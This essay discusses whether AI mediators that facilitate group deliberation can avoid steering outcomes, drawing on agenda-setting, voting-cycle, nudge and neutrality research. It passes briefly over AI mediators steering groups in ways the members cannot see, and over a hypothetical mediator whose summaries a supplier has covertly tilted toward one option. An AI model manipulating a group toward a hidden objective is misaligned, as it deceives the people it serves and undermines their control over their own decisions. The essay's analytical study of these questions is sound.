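# Can a decision-support system facilitate a group's deliberation without steering it?

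## Facilitation, influence and steering

A facilitator is a person or system that manages how a group deliberates without deciding its conclusion or arguing for one. Roger Schwarz defines a facilitator as someone who is acceptable to every member of the group, is "substantively neutral" and has no authority over the decision (reproduced in Eastern Kentucky University's guide to facilitation). In the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), facilitators commit to "impartiality toward content" and to keeping their influence on outcomes small. They also acknowledge that anything they do is "an intervention that may affect the process".

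Large language models, the software behind chatbots, now do some of a facilitator's work, such as summarising discussions, prompting quiet members and drafting statements for a vote. A system in this role is an AI mediator. Its suppliers and users usually assume that the group alone decides. Whether that can be true depends on what influence, steering and neutrality mean.

In a hypothetical case, a town committee of five has £100,000 to divide between road repairs, the library and a youth club. The members discuss it in a group chat. Two want most of the money for the roads and two want most of it for the library. The fifth, who keeps the youth club's accounts and types slowly, wants a three-way split. An AI mediator is instructed to keep the discussion fair and take no side. Partway through, it posts a summary that includes the fifth member's only remark so far, that the club will close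 without £25,000. Nobody had replied to the remark before, but after reading the summary the others discuss it, and the club gets its £25,000. The mediator recommended nothing and all five voted as they liked, but if the summary had omitted the remark, the club might have received £10,000 or nothing.

### What a facilitator controls

Summaries are only one of the things a facilitator controls. An organiser sometimes decides some of the items in the following list in advance, but somebody has to decide each one.

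- The question. "How should we divide the money?" and "How much can we take from the roads?" start the committee from different places.
- The options. A plan missing from the mediator's list can win only if a member thinks to put it back.
- The order of topics. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied a vote on the aircraft fleet of a large flying club to which they belonged. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, control of the agenda is enough to control the decision.
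- Who speaks. A prompt to a silent member brings in facts and opinions that the others would not have heard.
- What the summary contains. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, read the transcripts of chats with AI mediators and found that the mediators often restated one member's outlying proposal. That can turn it into an anchor, a number near which later proposals stay.
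- How agreement is recorded. The mediator can treat silence as consent, ask everyone to type yes, or draft a group statement, a text meant to express what all members can accept.
- The voting rule.
- When discussion stops. An early close helps whichever option is ahead at that moment.

The voting rule can change the winner even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the committee votes on three plans: mostly roads, mostly library, and the three-way split. Two members rank them roads, split, library. Two rank them library, split, roads. The fifth ranks them split, roads, library. If the rule eliminates the plan with the fewest first choices, the split drops out, the fifth member's vote passes to the roads plan, and roads wins three to two. If the mediator compares the plans in pairs instead, the split wins, because it beats each of the other plans three to two.

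AI mediators that draft statements have a counting rule built into their software. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe one, the Habermas Machine, that writes many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and runs a simulated election to choose which ones the members see. They point out that a designer could change the counting rule to amplify minority voices. Members who read only the winning statements could not easily tell which rule had picked them.

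### Influence, steering and manipulation

Influence is any difference the facilitator makes to what members think or what the group decides, compared with a stated baseline. In the imagined committee, the mediator had influence if the youth club would otherwise have received a different sum. Influence alone does not show bias. The same mediator might restate a remark about library hours in a second town and one about potholes in a third. The mediator would change each committee's decision, but over a thousand committees, youth clubs, libraries and road repairs might receive the same average shares as they would have without the mediator.

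Steering is influence that pushes decisions in a consistent direction across groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the mediator tends to restate remarks that name an exact sum, and supporters of youth clubs name exact sums more often than other people do because the clubs need a fixed amount to stay open. Youth clubs then gain in committee after committee, although nobody wrote a rule about them.

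Parisi and colleagues measured a shift of this sort with real money. Groups of three discussed how to split a donation budget among charities, in five-minute chats with or without an AI mediator. The mediators did not significantly change how closely members agreed. But the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower under a mediator that followed a list of facilitation principles, and 3.8 points lower under one that mainly summarised. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, but both differences were significant at the 0.001 level and would survive a correction for testing nine charities and two mediators.

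Steering is hidden when the members do not know of it and could not detect it from their own discussion. This can happen even when all five committee members can read every summary and every summary is accurate, because the pattern is visible only to someone who compares many committees. Steering can also be open. If the council has the mediator remind every committee that late road repairs cost more, and the reminder carries the council's name, the mediator is steering toward roads, but the members can discount the reminder.

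Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Equating it with hidden influence, as one popular version does, leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people generally notice and still call manipulative. The most useful definition for facilitators is in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where AI manipulation means covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from that person. Steering can be hidden without serving any objective. The mediator that restates exact sums, for example, has no objective of funding youth clubs. It would be manipulation if a paving contractor had paid the supplier to tilt the summaries toward road repairs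 without the members' knowledge.

Many cases fall between those two. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four features that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and a system can have some without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an algorithm manipulates people if its designers took too little care over how it would influence them, whatever they intended. On that view, a supplier might be responsible for manipulation because it never compared results across committees.

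### Three kinds of neutrality

The word "neutral" hides a similar ambiguity, which political philosophers know from arguments about the state. The political theorist Alan Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, pictures a government that adopts a policy with certain intentions and certain expected effects. Neutrality can then be a property of the intentions, of the effects or of the policy itself. Carried over to a facilitator, this gives three standards:

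- Neutrality of effect: the facilitator leaves every option exactly as likely to win as it was at the baseline.
- Neutrality of aim: the facilitator does not act in order to help or hinder any option.
- Neutrality of procedure: the facilitator applies the same rules to every member and option, whatever results.

Let b(x) be the probability that option x wins at the baseline and f(x) the probability that it wins with the facilitator. The facilitator is neutral in effect if f(x) − b(x) = 0 for every x. If each group chooses exactly one option, these differences add up to zero, so whatever one option gains the others lose. If the group is dividing a budget, b(x) and f(x) are average shares instead. The comparison should also be between groups that start with the same opinions, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel out in an overall average. For example, a mediator that closes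 every discussion early favours roads in towns where roads led at the start and the library in towns where the library led.

A facilitator can meet two of these standards and fail the third. Suppose that in unchaired committees the four talkative members fill the chat and the youth club receives £10,000 on average. When the mediator gives all five members equal time, the fifth member explains the accounts and the club receives £25,000 on average. The mediator did not aim to help the club and applied one rule to everybody, so its aim and procedure were neutral, but its effect was not. Patten describes a comparable case in which a town opens a field to any team sport. The many softball players benefit at once, but the cricketers, who have the same right to the field, are still too few to form a team.

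In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which a group finds the best option only if members pool facts that each holds privately. The groups chose among three candidates for a faculty job, and each member's own information pointed to a different one. An AI facilitator summarised the chat, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not have favoured the best candidate on purpose. Of the 46 groups without the facilitator, 15 agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member in private.

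Some of that gain may reflect a greater willingness to agree on anyone, since the odds of a unanimous vote, whichever candidate won, rose about fourfold. Even so, a facilitator with a neutral aim made one option much more likely to win. It steered the group by the definition above, and most people would be glad that it did. Its devil's-advocate rule is harder to classify, because it named no candidate but always put the burden on whichever one was ahead.

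A mediator can also be neutral only in its effect, as when it is built to promote the library but every committee ignores its hints.

Patten criticizes both of the usual standards of neutrality as they apply to states. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because almost every policy, including the legal protection of basic liberties, makes some ways of life easier than others. Neutrality of intention is too lax. A government might establish the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority, without any view on whether the religion is true, and few people would call that neutral. Similarly, a mediator told only to finish quickly has no aim concerning roads or youth clubs, but it may still drop minority proposals because they take time.

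### Compared with what?

Any claim of steering compares what groups decided with what they would have decided under some other arrangement, the baseline. Nobody can run the same committee twice from the same starting point, so researchers randomly assign many groups to different conditions and compare the averages. The measured size of the steering therefore depends on which condition they use as the baseline. In the charity experiment, the principles-based mediator lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 points compared with no mediator, but by only 1.7 points compared with the summarising mediator.

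Studies commonly use a group without a facilitator as the baseline because that is often the practical alternative. Córdova and colleagues justify this choice by saying that most groups meet without one, and Parisi and colleagues note that hardly anyone hires a professional for a five-minute meeting. But a discussion without a facilitator is not necessarily neutral. A speaker in *Opening the black box*, a conversation about facilitation, argues that removing the facilitator leaves power relations in place and uncontested. If the two most senior members of a committee get their way whenever there is no facilitator, a shift away from that result partly reflects a reduction in their dominance.

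Another possible baseline is a human facilitator, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) included in its experiment on AI facilitation. This comparison suits an organisation considering replacing its human facilitators with software, but it won't reveal any steering the two have in common. If both increase support equally for the option with the most vocal supporters, the difference between them is zero.

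Other baselines isolate a particular cause. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied how talking to an AI model about a policy changes opinions. About a quarter of their participants talked to the model about travel instead, which separates the effect of discussing the policy from the effect of chatting with a machine at all. Patten requires only that a baseline be "appropriate". Experiments cannot settle which baseline is appropriate, so whoever chooses one has to argue for it.

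### Three positions

One view is that steering is unavoidable, because somebody must choose an order, a wording and a default (together known as choice architecture), and every such choice favours something. Another is that a fair procedure is neutral enough, whatever the group concludes. Deliberative polls try to meet this standard by giving a random sample of people balanced reading and moderated discussion. A third view, which Hewitt and colleagues partly share, is that influence should be judged by whether people change their minds because of facts and reasons they would themselves endorse.

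These positions differ over values, but they also depend on facts. If facilitators' small choices mostly cancel out over many groups, it matters much less that no choice is perfectly neutral. If equal rules regularly produce lopsided results that members cannot see, a fair procedure protects them less than its defenders suppose. Anyone who judges influence by its quality must be able to tell a change of mind caused by a new fact from one caused by repetition or wording, and a single summary can contain all three. AI mediators also raise the engineering question of whether anyone can build a goal-free facilitator, one with no preference among the group's possible conclusions and no objective that one of them would serve better than the others.

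## The case that steering cannot be avoided

The best-known argument that nobody can present a choice neutrally comes from behavioural economics, and its usual examples are cafeterias and pension plans. Two other arguments, one from research on decision-support software and one from the mathematics of voting, apply more directly to facilitators.

### The inevitability argument

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Something has to come first. If it is fruit, customers eat more fruit, and if it is cake, they eat more cake, so the director affects what they eat whether she wants to or not. Applied to a facilitator, the reasoning runs:

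1. A facilitator has to present the options somehow.
2. How it presents them affects what people choose.
3. Therefore it cannot avoid affecting what people choose.

The first premise is hard to deny, though people have tried to avoid it. An employer might set no default for its savings plan and make every employee tick yes or no. Sunstein and Thaler reply that a compulsory choice is also an arrangement with its own effect. At one American company, 49% of new employees joined the savings plan when they had to fill in a form to enrol, and 86% joined when the company enrolled everyone who did not object. Where employers made people choose, more joined than when they had to enrol themselves, but fewer than when enrolment was automatic.

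The second premise depends on how settled people's preferences are. Sunstein and Thaler describe an accidental experiment with car insurance. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and gave no right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for that right. Pennsylvania's standard policy was more expensive and included the right, and 75% of drivers kept it. People in the two states are unlikely to have valued the right to sue so differently. But Sunstein and Thaler also accept that no default would get most people to save 99% of their income. In the town committee, the two members who came to get the roads repaired will probably vote for the roads whatever the list looks like. The order of the list has more influence on an undecided member, who settles the result in a close vote.

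The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected that people can overcome such influences, because asking them to give reasons for a choice can weaken the effect of its wording. A deliberating group spends much of its time asking for reasons, so it may be better protected than customers choosing food in a cafeteria. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, answer that people's attention is limited. They imagine a student who reads posters about how the cafeteria's layout affects him, heeds them for a while, and then forgets them when his exams approach. A committee has the same difficulty, since its members may question each other closely about the youth club's accounts without wondering why the summary began with the roads.

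Even if both premises are true, they show only that the mediator cannot match every possible baseline at once. Suppose the roads plan has a 50% chance of winning when the mediator lists it first and a 44% chance when the mediator lists the library first. Whichever order the mediator uses, the plan's chance differs from what it would have been under the other. But if the baseline is the order the committee's clerk has always used, the mediator can use that order too, and its list then has no influence.

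### Unavoidable effects and intended ones

Sunstein and Thaler drew a bolder conclusion. They wrote that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", where paternalism means trying to influence people's choices to make them better off. Planners should therefore, they argued, choose the most beneficial arrangement. By the same reasoning, a facilitator who will affect the decision anyway may as well push the group towards a good one.

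Planners inevitably influence people, but it does not follow that they inevitably act as paternalists, as Kelly (2013) argues in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*. In his version of the cafeteria example, the director can give the best spot to sea bass flown in from Chile, which is better for her customers' health, or to a local egg salad, which is better for the environment. She can use the evidence on food placement to predict how much of each she will sell, but not to decide whether to care more about her customers or about everybody else. A director who takes bribes from suppliers could use the same evidence.

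Other critics think the intention itself makes a moral difference. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". On their view, this shaping is not excused by the fact that an unplanned layout would have affected people just as strongly. If a mediator favours roads on purpose, the committee is partly under someone else's control, rather than just unlucky in the summaries it received. Pedersen disagrees. She argues that because the designer of a choice contributes to what people choose in any case, it is often within the designer's rights to consider what that contribution will be.

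Ivanković and Moles defend a narrower version of the inevitability argument, which covers only designers who can reliably predict the effect of each available arrangement. Their example is Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who knows roughly how customers will respond to every layout, including the one she inherited. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she had to pick some layout and knew the likely effect of each, so keeping the old one would have been as much her choice as changing it. Ivanković and Moles contrast her with Naïve Bill, who knows the effect of only one layout and decides to try it. The customer has a fair complaint against Bill, because Bill could have left the cafeteria alone without knowingly influencing anyone's choices.

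Carolyn does not need to know what any particular customer will eat. Ivanković and Moles compare her to the designer of a casino, who cannot say whether a given gambler will pull the lever again but can arrange things so that most gamblers go home poorer. Detecting steering would require the same kind of knowledge about overall effects. The company behind an AI mediator is well placed to get it, because if it keeps transcripts from thousands of committees, it can find out what each habit of its software does. Artificial intelligence therefore seems at least as likely to create choice architects as to eliminate their role, which Ivanković and Moles remark in a footnote it might one day do. Once the company learns that restating exact sums brings youth clubs more money, it starts to resemble Carolyn, because either keeping or dropping the habit is then a decision about youth clubs.

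The weakest step in this argument is the claim that foreseeing an effect is morally close to intending it. Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people tended to describe a harmful side effect as intentional if the person who caused it had foreseen it. As they acknowledge, people usually did not say the same of beneficial side effects, so the experiments may be better evidence of how people assign blame than of what intention is. Intending and foreseeing also differ in practice, because only a supplier that intends to help youth clubs will look for new ways to do so when the first one fails.

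Even if the step is sound, the narrower argument gives no reason to pick one arrangement over another. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge that it shows only that an arrangement isn't morally better just because nobody designed it. A supplier that could predict the effects of ten styles of summary could choose the one that best promoted the library, but it could also choose the one that changed the committees' decisions least.

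### How large the effects are

How much this matters depends on the size of the effects. Nudges are changes to choice architecture that leave every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of them, with about 2.1 million participants. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.43 (corrected from the 0.45 first published). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average person who received a nudge scored higher than about two-thirds of those who did not.

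However, studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that find none. Mertens and colleagues detected this publication bias and judged it moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how the bias might work. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. At 0.04, the average person who received a nudge would have scored higher than about 52% of those who did not. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

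The averages combine types of nudge that differ in ways important to facilitators. The types Mertens and colleagues distinguished include information nudges, which change the information people receive, for example by rewording it or adding a label, and structural nudges, which change the structure of the choice, for example by setting a default. In the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, the data on information nudges were about 34 times as likely if their average effect was zero as if it was not. For structural nudges, the estimated average effect was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data did not settle whether it was zero. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism. This suggests that a mediator that treats silence as consent may affect decisions more than one that words its summaries clumsily, although few of these studies involved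 anything like a meeting.

An average effect near zero does not refute the second premise of the inevitability argument, which requires only that presentation makes a difference, in either direction. A nudge that backfires has still changed what people chose, and Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the spread of true effects implied by the bias-corrected models, which the two critical papers did not report. In the model that Maier and colleagues used, the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around their average of 0.04. Those in the intended direction average 0.26, and the same distribution implies that the rest average roughly 0.2 in the opposite direction.

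That calculation assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, and that 91% of published results are positive because many negative ones went unpublished. Replication Index points out that the data fit about as well if most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a great deal, and hardly any backfire. Some arrangements have real effects under either explanation, but under the second, many choices about presentation are close to harmless, and a careful facilitator might be able to stick to those.

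There are reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. The largest effect in the data, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. Most people would hesitate to group that with a reworded letter, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless. Effects are also smaller in ordinary use. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials run by two organisations that design nudges for governments. The nudges in journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the 126 trials raised it by 1.4 points. A shift of 1.4 points would rarely change the decision of one committee of five, but across thousands of committees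 it would change where a good deal of money goes.

Telling people about a nudge may not remove its effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports evidence that people respond to nudges about equally whether or not they are told about them, and that whether they already wanted the option matters more. If that holds for committees, a notice saying "this summary may affect your decision" would be honest but would protect members little. But the studies behind all these estimates mostly concern individuals choosing for themselves. In a group, one member may notice that a list is slanted and correct it for everyone, or a member swayed by the list may persuade the rest. Only experiments on facilitated groups can show which happens more often.

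### Restriction and guidance in software

A cafeteria influences people through what they see first. Software does too, and it also determines what they can do. Mark Silver, an information systems researcher, analysed this around 1990, when a decision-support system was typically a program that helped a manager with forecasts and budgets.

Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that these systems limit managers as well as adding to their abilities. A manager who relies on one can follow only the decision processes that its functions allow, which are a subset of those the manager might have used. He called this property restrictiveness. Suppose the town committee uses a tool with three sliders, for roads, library and youth club, which must add up to £100,000. The tool makes it easy to try out different splits, but it has no option for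 holding back £20,000 until the spring, giving the club a loan, or asking the council for more.

The other property is guidance, meaning that a system may affect how users exercise the judgement it leaves to them. In *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, Silver (1991) distinguished judgements about what to do next from predictions and evaluations, and noted that a system can guide either kind "deliberately or inadvertently". If the committee's tool opens with all three sliders at £33,333, it guides the members towards equal shares. The programmer may have chosen those positions because equal shares seemed fair, or only because the sliders needed a starting position.

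The two properties trade off against each other. If a tool lets the committee do only one thing, there are no choices to guide. Removing restrictions leaves more to the members' judgement, so the software has more opportunities to guide them. An AI mediator built on a language model is much less restrictive than a set of sliders, since members can type any comment or request. But the software selects what to reply, which question to ask next and which remark to repeat, and each of those selections is guidance in Silver's sense. A designer who tries to eliminate influence by making the system more open may only replace the influence of limited options with the influence of the mediator's replies.

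Silver's account also fits human facilitators. *Facilitation, GSS, and Training as Sources of Process Restrictiveness and Guidance* reports a laboratory experiment on groups using meeting software, which treated the facilitator, the software's settings and the members' training as possible sources of restriction and guidance. The study starts from the observation that groups often ignore the software and the method it is supposed to support, and go back to their familiar ways of deciding. This is an important limit on the argument, because a restriction affects the decision only if the members would otherwise have done the thing it prevents. The missing loan button, for example, has no effect if nobody on the committee would have thought of a loan. Similarly, guidance affects the decision only if the members follow it.

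Silver (1990) noted that researchers agreed that decision-support systems change how people and organisations decide, but disagreed about whether designers were agents of "directed" or "nondirected" change. Some thought the designer should aim for a particular change, and others that the system should help users change in whatever way they found useful. Inadvertent guidance complicates the second view, because a designer who aims for no particular change can still build a system that leads most of its users to the same result, as the sliders that open at equal shares may do.

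### Agendas and voting cycles

The inevitability argument and Silver's account both concern people whose judgement a facilitator might sway. But in some votes, the facilitator can determine the result even when every member's preferences are fixed.

Suppose three members must choose one of three projects, A, B or C. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In a vote between A and B, A wins two to one, because the first and third members prefer it. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no member's own ranking is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

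If the facilitator puts two projects to a vote and then pits the winner against the remaining one, there are three possible agendas:

- A against B, then the winner against C. A wins the first vote and C wins the second.
- B against C, then the winner against A. B wins the first vote and A wins the second.
- C against A, then the winner against B. C wins the first vote and B wins the second.

Whichever project enters last wins. The facilitator has to choose one of these agendas, and that choice determines the winning project, even if it is made at random. Every vote is fair and every member votes honestly. A member who sees only the two votes held would have no reason to suspect that a different order would have changed the winner.

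In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that cycles can be far more extensive than this. He considered options that differ in at least two respects, such as spending on roads and spending on the library, so that each option is a point on a map. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers options nearer to it. McKelvey showed that if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other. Someone who knew all the voters' preferences and controlled the agenda could start from a plan that most people liked and finish with one that hardly anybody wanted.

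A simple budget example shows how this can happen, though the preferences in it are of a different kind from McKelvey's. Suppose three members divide £100,000 by majority vote. The first cares only about money for roads, the second only about money for the library and the third only about money for the youth club. They begin with £34,000 for roads and £33,000 each for the library and the club. The chair proposes £50,000 each for roads and the club, and nothing for the library. The first and third members gain, so the proposal passes. The chair then proposes £98,000 for roads, £2,000 for the library and nothing for the club. The first and second members gain, so this passes too.

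The trick works only because the third member voted for the first proposal without considering what might come next. Had they foreseen the second proposal, they would have voted to keep the equal split. McKelvey's chains also require voters who consider each vote in isolation, and a chair who knows what those voters want. Human chairs seldom have such detailed information, but an AI mediator may have more of it, since some already predict how each member would rank candidate statements.

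The standard reply to the agenda argument is that many groups have a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If members vote sincerely, this option wins under every pairwise agenda, because it must enter the voting at some point and it then wins that vote and every later one. A facilitator therefore cannot change the result by reordering the pairs.

Condorcet winners are common when the options lie along a single scale. If the only question is how much to spend on roads, and each member prefers amounts closer to his or her own ideal, the median member's ideal beats every other amount. A proposal to spend more loses the votes of the median member and everyone who wanted less, who together form a majority. Cycles are also fairly rare in small groups with few options. Three members can rank three projects in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce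 a cycle, so if all rankings were equally likely, the order of pairwise votes would matter in one committee out of 18. Real preferences are not random, and cycles are most likely where every member wants a larger share of the same fixed sum.

But this reply covers only votes between pairs of options. In the agendas that Plott and Levine used for their flying club, each question divided the remaining options into two groups, and a vote eliminated one. In their model, a member might pick the group with their favourite option, avoid the group with the worst, or compare the groups' average appeal. Plott and Levine also found that the design of the agenda could change the choice in laboratory committees, whose members earned different amounts depending on which option won.

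A question of this sort can defeat a Condorcet winner, such as the three-way split in the town committee of five. Suppose the mediator first asks, "Shall we spread the money around or concentrate it on one thing?" The four members who most want roads or the library vote to concentrate it, which eliminates the split. Roads then beats the library with the fifth member's vote. The question seems a sensible one to start with, and the mediator need not have known it would help roads.

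The two library supporters, who prefer the split to the roads plan, could have prevented this. If they had realised that concentrating the money would lead to a victory for roads, they could have joined the fifth member in voting to spread it. The agenda therefore controls the result only when two conditions hold. First, there is no Condorcet winner, or the rules allow something other than votes between pairs. Second, the members do not see where the agenda leads or cannot coordinate to stop it. Hurried groups with several options will often meet both conditions, but a group that has narrowed its choice to two options will not.

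### From influence to a consistent direction

None of these arguments shows that steering is unavoidable, because none shows that facilitators must push different groups in the same direction. In the cycle of three projects, a mediator that picked the agenda at random would determine the winner every time, but over many committees A, B and C would each win about a third of the time.

The same can be true of presentation. Suppose that being listed first adds 6 percentage points to an option's chance of winning and takes 3 points from each of the other two. A mediator that always lists roads first gives roads a 6-point advantage. If it shuffles the list for each committee, roads gains 6 points in a third of the committees and loses 3 in the rest, so the average change is zero. The order still influences each committee, but it doesn't favor any option overall.

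Shuffling the options evens out the advantage of first place only if that advantage is the same for every option, and it may be larger for an unfamiliar one. Suppose first place adds 2 points for roads, which everyone knows about, 6 for the library and 10 for the youth club, and each time the other two options lose that amount between them, split equally. Under a perfectly random order, which treats the three options identically, the club still gains 2 points on average and roads loses 2, compared with what would happen if order had no effect.

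Many of a facilitator's choices cannot be randomised. Ivanković and Moles doubt that anyone could say what a random park layout would be, or how a doctor could randomise the way she explains a diagnosis. Summaries pose the same problem, because there is no complete set of possible summaries to draw from. Ivanković and Moles add that a designer who removes the harmful arrangements before picking one at random has already started to choose. Likewise, a mediator that excluded misleading summaries before picking one at random would have to decide which ones were misleading.

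Habits are the more likely source of steering. A chair who likes to take the cheapest proposal first will tend to introduce the most expensive one last, so in committees with a voting cycle the most expensive proposal will tend to win. Human chairs have different habits, and the effects of some may cancel out across a country, but copies of the same AI mediator share the same habits. If one product serves ten thousand committees, a habit that would have affected only one chair's committee can influence all of them in the same way. This makes steering more likely, but whether a given habit favours any option, and by how much, is an empirical question.

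It is easier to avoid trying to steer a group than to avoid affecting what it decides. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) insists that choice architecture "cannot be wished away", but he accepts that its designers can aspire to neutrality between religions, between men and women, and across political views. A facilitator can likewise aim to be neutral while accepting that its order of topics, questions and summaries will sometimes change who wins.

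## The case that a fair procedure is neutral enough

Voters expect election officials to apply the same rules to every candidate, not to give every candidate the same chance of winning. Losers usually accept the result because the rules were the same for everyone. Many designers of public deliberation think about facilitators in the same way. They believe no facilitator can promise neutrality of effect, and none needs to, because a decision is legitimate if the rules that led to it favoured no one.

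### The argument from neutral aims

The distinction between neutral aims and neutral effects comes from arguments about how a state should treat citizens who disagree about what makes a life good. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), thought that a just state could be neutral in aim between such outlooks, but he gave up on neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises his reasoning that schools, for example, inevitably tilt the social climate towards some outlooks, and that trying to cancel this out is futile. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, likewise looked for neutrality in the reasons a state gives for its policies, not in their consequences. Patten adds that liberals do not think anyone owes compensation to people whom a fair policy disadvantages, such as those with expensive tastes.

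Applied to a facilitator, the argument runs:

1. Every way of running a discussion helps some options more than another way would, so a facilitator cannot be neutral in effect against every baseline.
2. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
3. Members who disagree about the best decision can still accept rules that treat every member and every option alike.
4. A decision is legitimate if it follows from rules that all the members have reason to accept.
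5. Therefore a facilitator that applies such rules, and does not aim at any result, leaves the group with a legitimate decision, even if other rules would have led to a different one.

The first two premises support the argument less than they seem to, because a facilitator can sometimes match one particular baseline, such as the clerk's usual order of topics. Members often wouldn't want neutrality of effect, which is a better reason for giving it up. For example, a mediator that had to cancel the youth club's gain from equal speaking time would have to stop the other members from acting on what they had learned.

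The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and on what it means to treat members and options alike. Patten proposes that a state should help or hinder rival outlooks equally, and should measure equality by what it puts in. He calls this neutrality of treatment. His example is a philanthropist with two projects to fund, who can give both the same amount of money or divide the money so that they come as close as possible to equal success. The two rules usually lead to different divisions, and neutrality of treatment requires equal amounts.

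Patten also acknowledges that his kind of neutrality rests on a non-neutral value, the belief that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own aims. Rawls did not claim that his principles were free of moral values either. A facilitator can similarly admit that equal speaking time depends on a belief in equality, and that someone who thinks the town's oldest families should decide will not find the rule neutral.

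A harder problem is that a neutral aim often doesn't determine what a facilitator should do. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) argues that if a system's aim leaves open how to produce its results, that choice has to draw on values from outside the aim. Suppose a mediator is told only to summarise the town committee's discussion fairly in 500 words. If every member gets an equal share, the roads and library plans get 200 words each and the three-way split gets 100. If every plan gets an equal share, the split gets about 167. If space depends on the number of messages, and the fifth member wrote one message out of fifty, the split gets 10. Even a designer with no opinion about the plans has to pick one of these rules.

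Defenders of fair procedure can reply that the members should choose the rules, preferably before they know whom each rule will help. This is a good answer for rules about allotting time and space, which a committee can understand and vote on in a few minutes. It is less helpful for the many small tendencies of a language model that nobody has written down as rules.

### How a deliberative poll tries to be fair

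The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, examines an unusually elaborate one, the EuroPolis poll of 2009, which dealt with European Union policy on migration and climate change. A deliberative poll has five main features:

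1. Random sampling. EuroPolis surveyed about 3,000 people, chose 600 at random to invite, and 348 came. Nobody with a stake in the result picks the participants, although those who accept may differ from those who stay at home.
2. A vetted briefing. Everyone receives the same material, with arguments for and against each policy. Experts drafted the EuroPolis briefing, and other experts and politicians from every political group in the European Parliament commented on it over three rounds of revision.
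3. Moderators who give no views. Participants talk in small groups, of which EuroPolis had 25. The moderators encourage shy people, restrain talkative ones and see that the group discusses the main arguments in the briefing, but they may not say whether an argument is right.
4. No demand for consensus. The groups don't have to agree on a conclusion, so nobody has to give way in order to finish.
5. Private questionnaires. Participants answer the same questions before and after, without declaring their answers to the group. EuroPolis did this four times: a week before the event, at its start, at its end and a week later.

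When a process doesn't end in a joint conclusion, the facilitator loses several of the powers they usually have, such as slanting the wording of a group statement or picking the voting rule. The drawback is that the poll doesn't produce a decision. A council can use the results as advice, but the town committee must eventually agree on how to divide its £100,000.

The organisers of a poll still choose the question and the briefing. Anicker found that the EuroPolis briefing, despite the vetting, treated migration almost entirely as an economic matter. Of the 33 arguments it listed for and against legal migration policies, 32 concerned costs, economic benefits or the needs of the labour market. The word "workers" appeared 30 times in these arguments, "migrants" 11 times and "people" once. The briefing mentioned the debate about cultural integration but set it aside as beyond its scope. It raised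 "brain drain" from poor countries only as an objection to unrestricted immigration, although the objection applies more strongly to policies that select skilled migrants.

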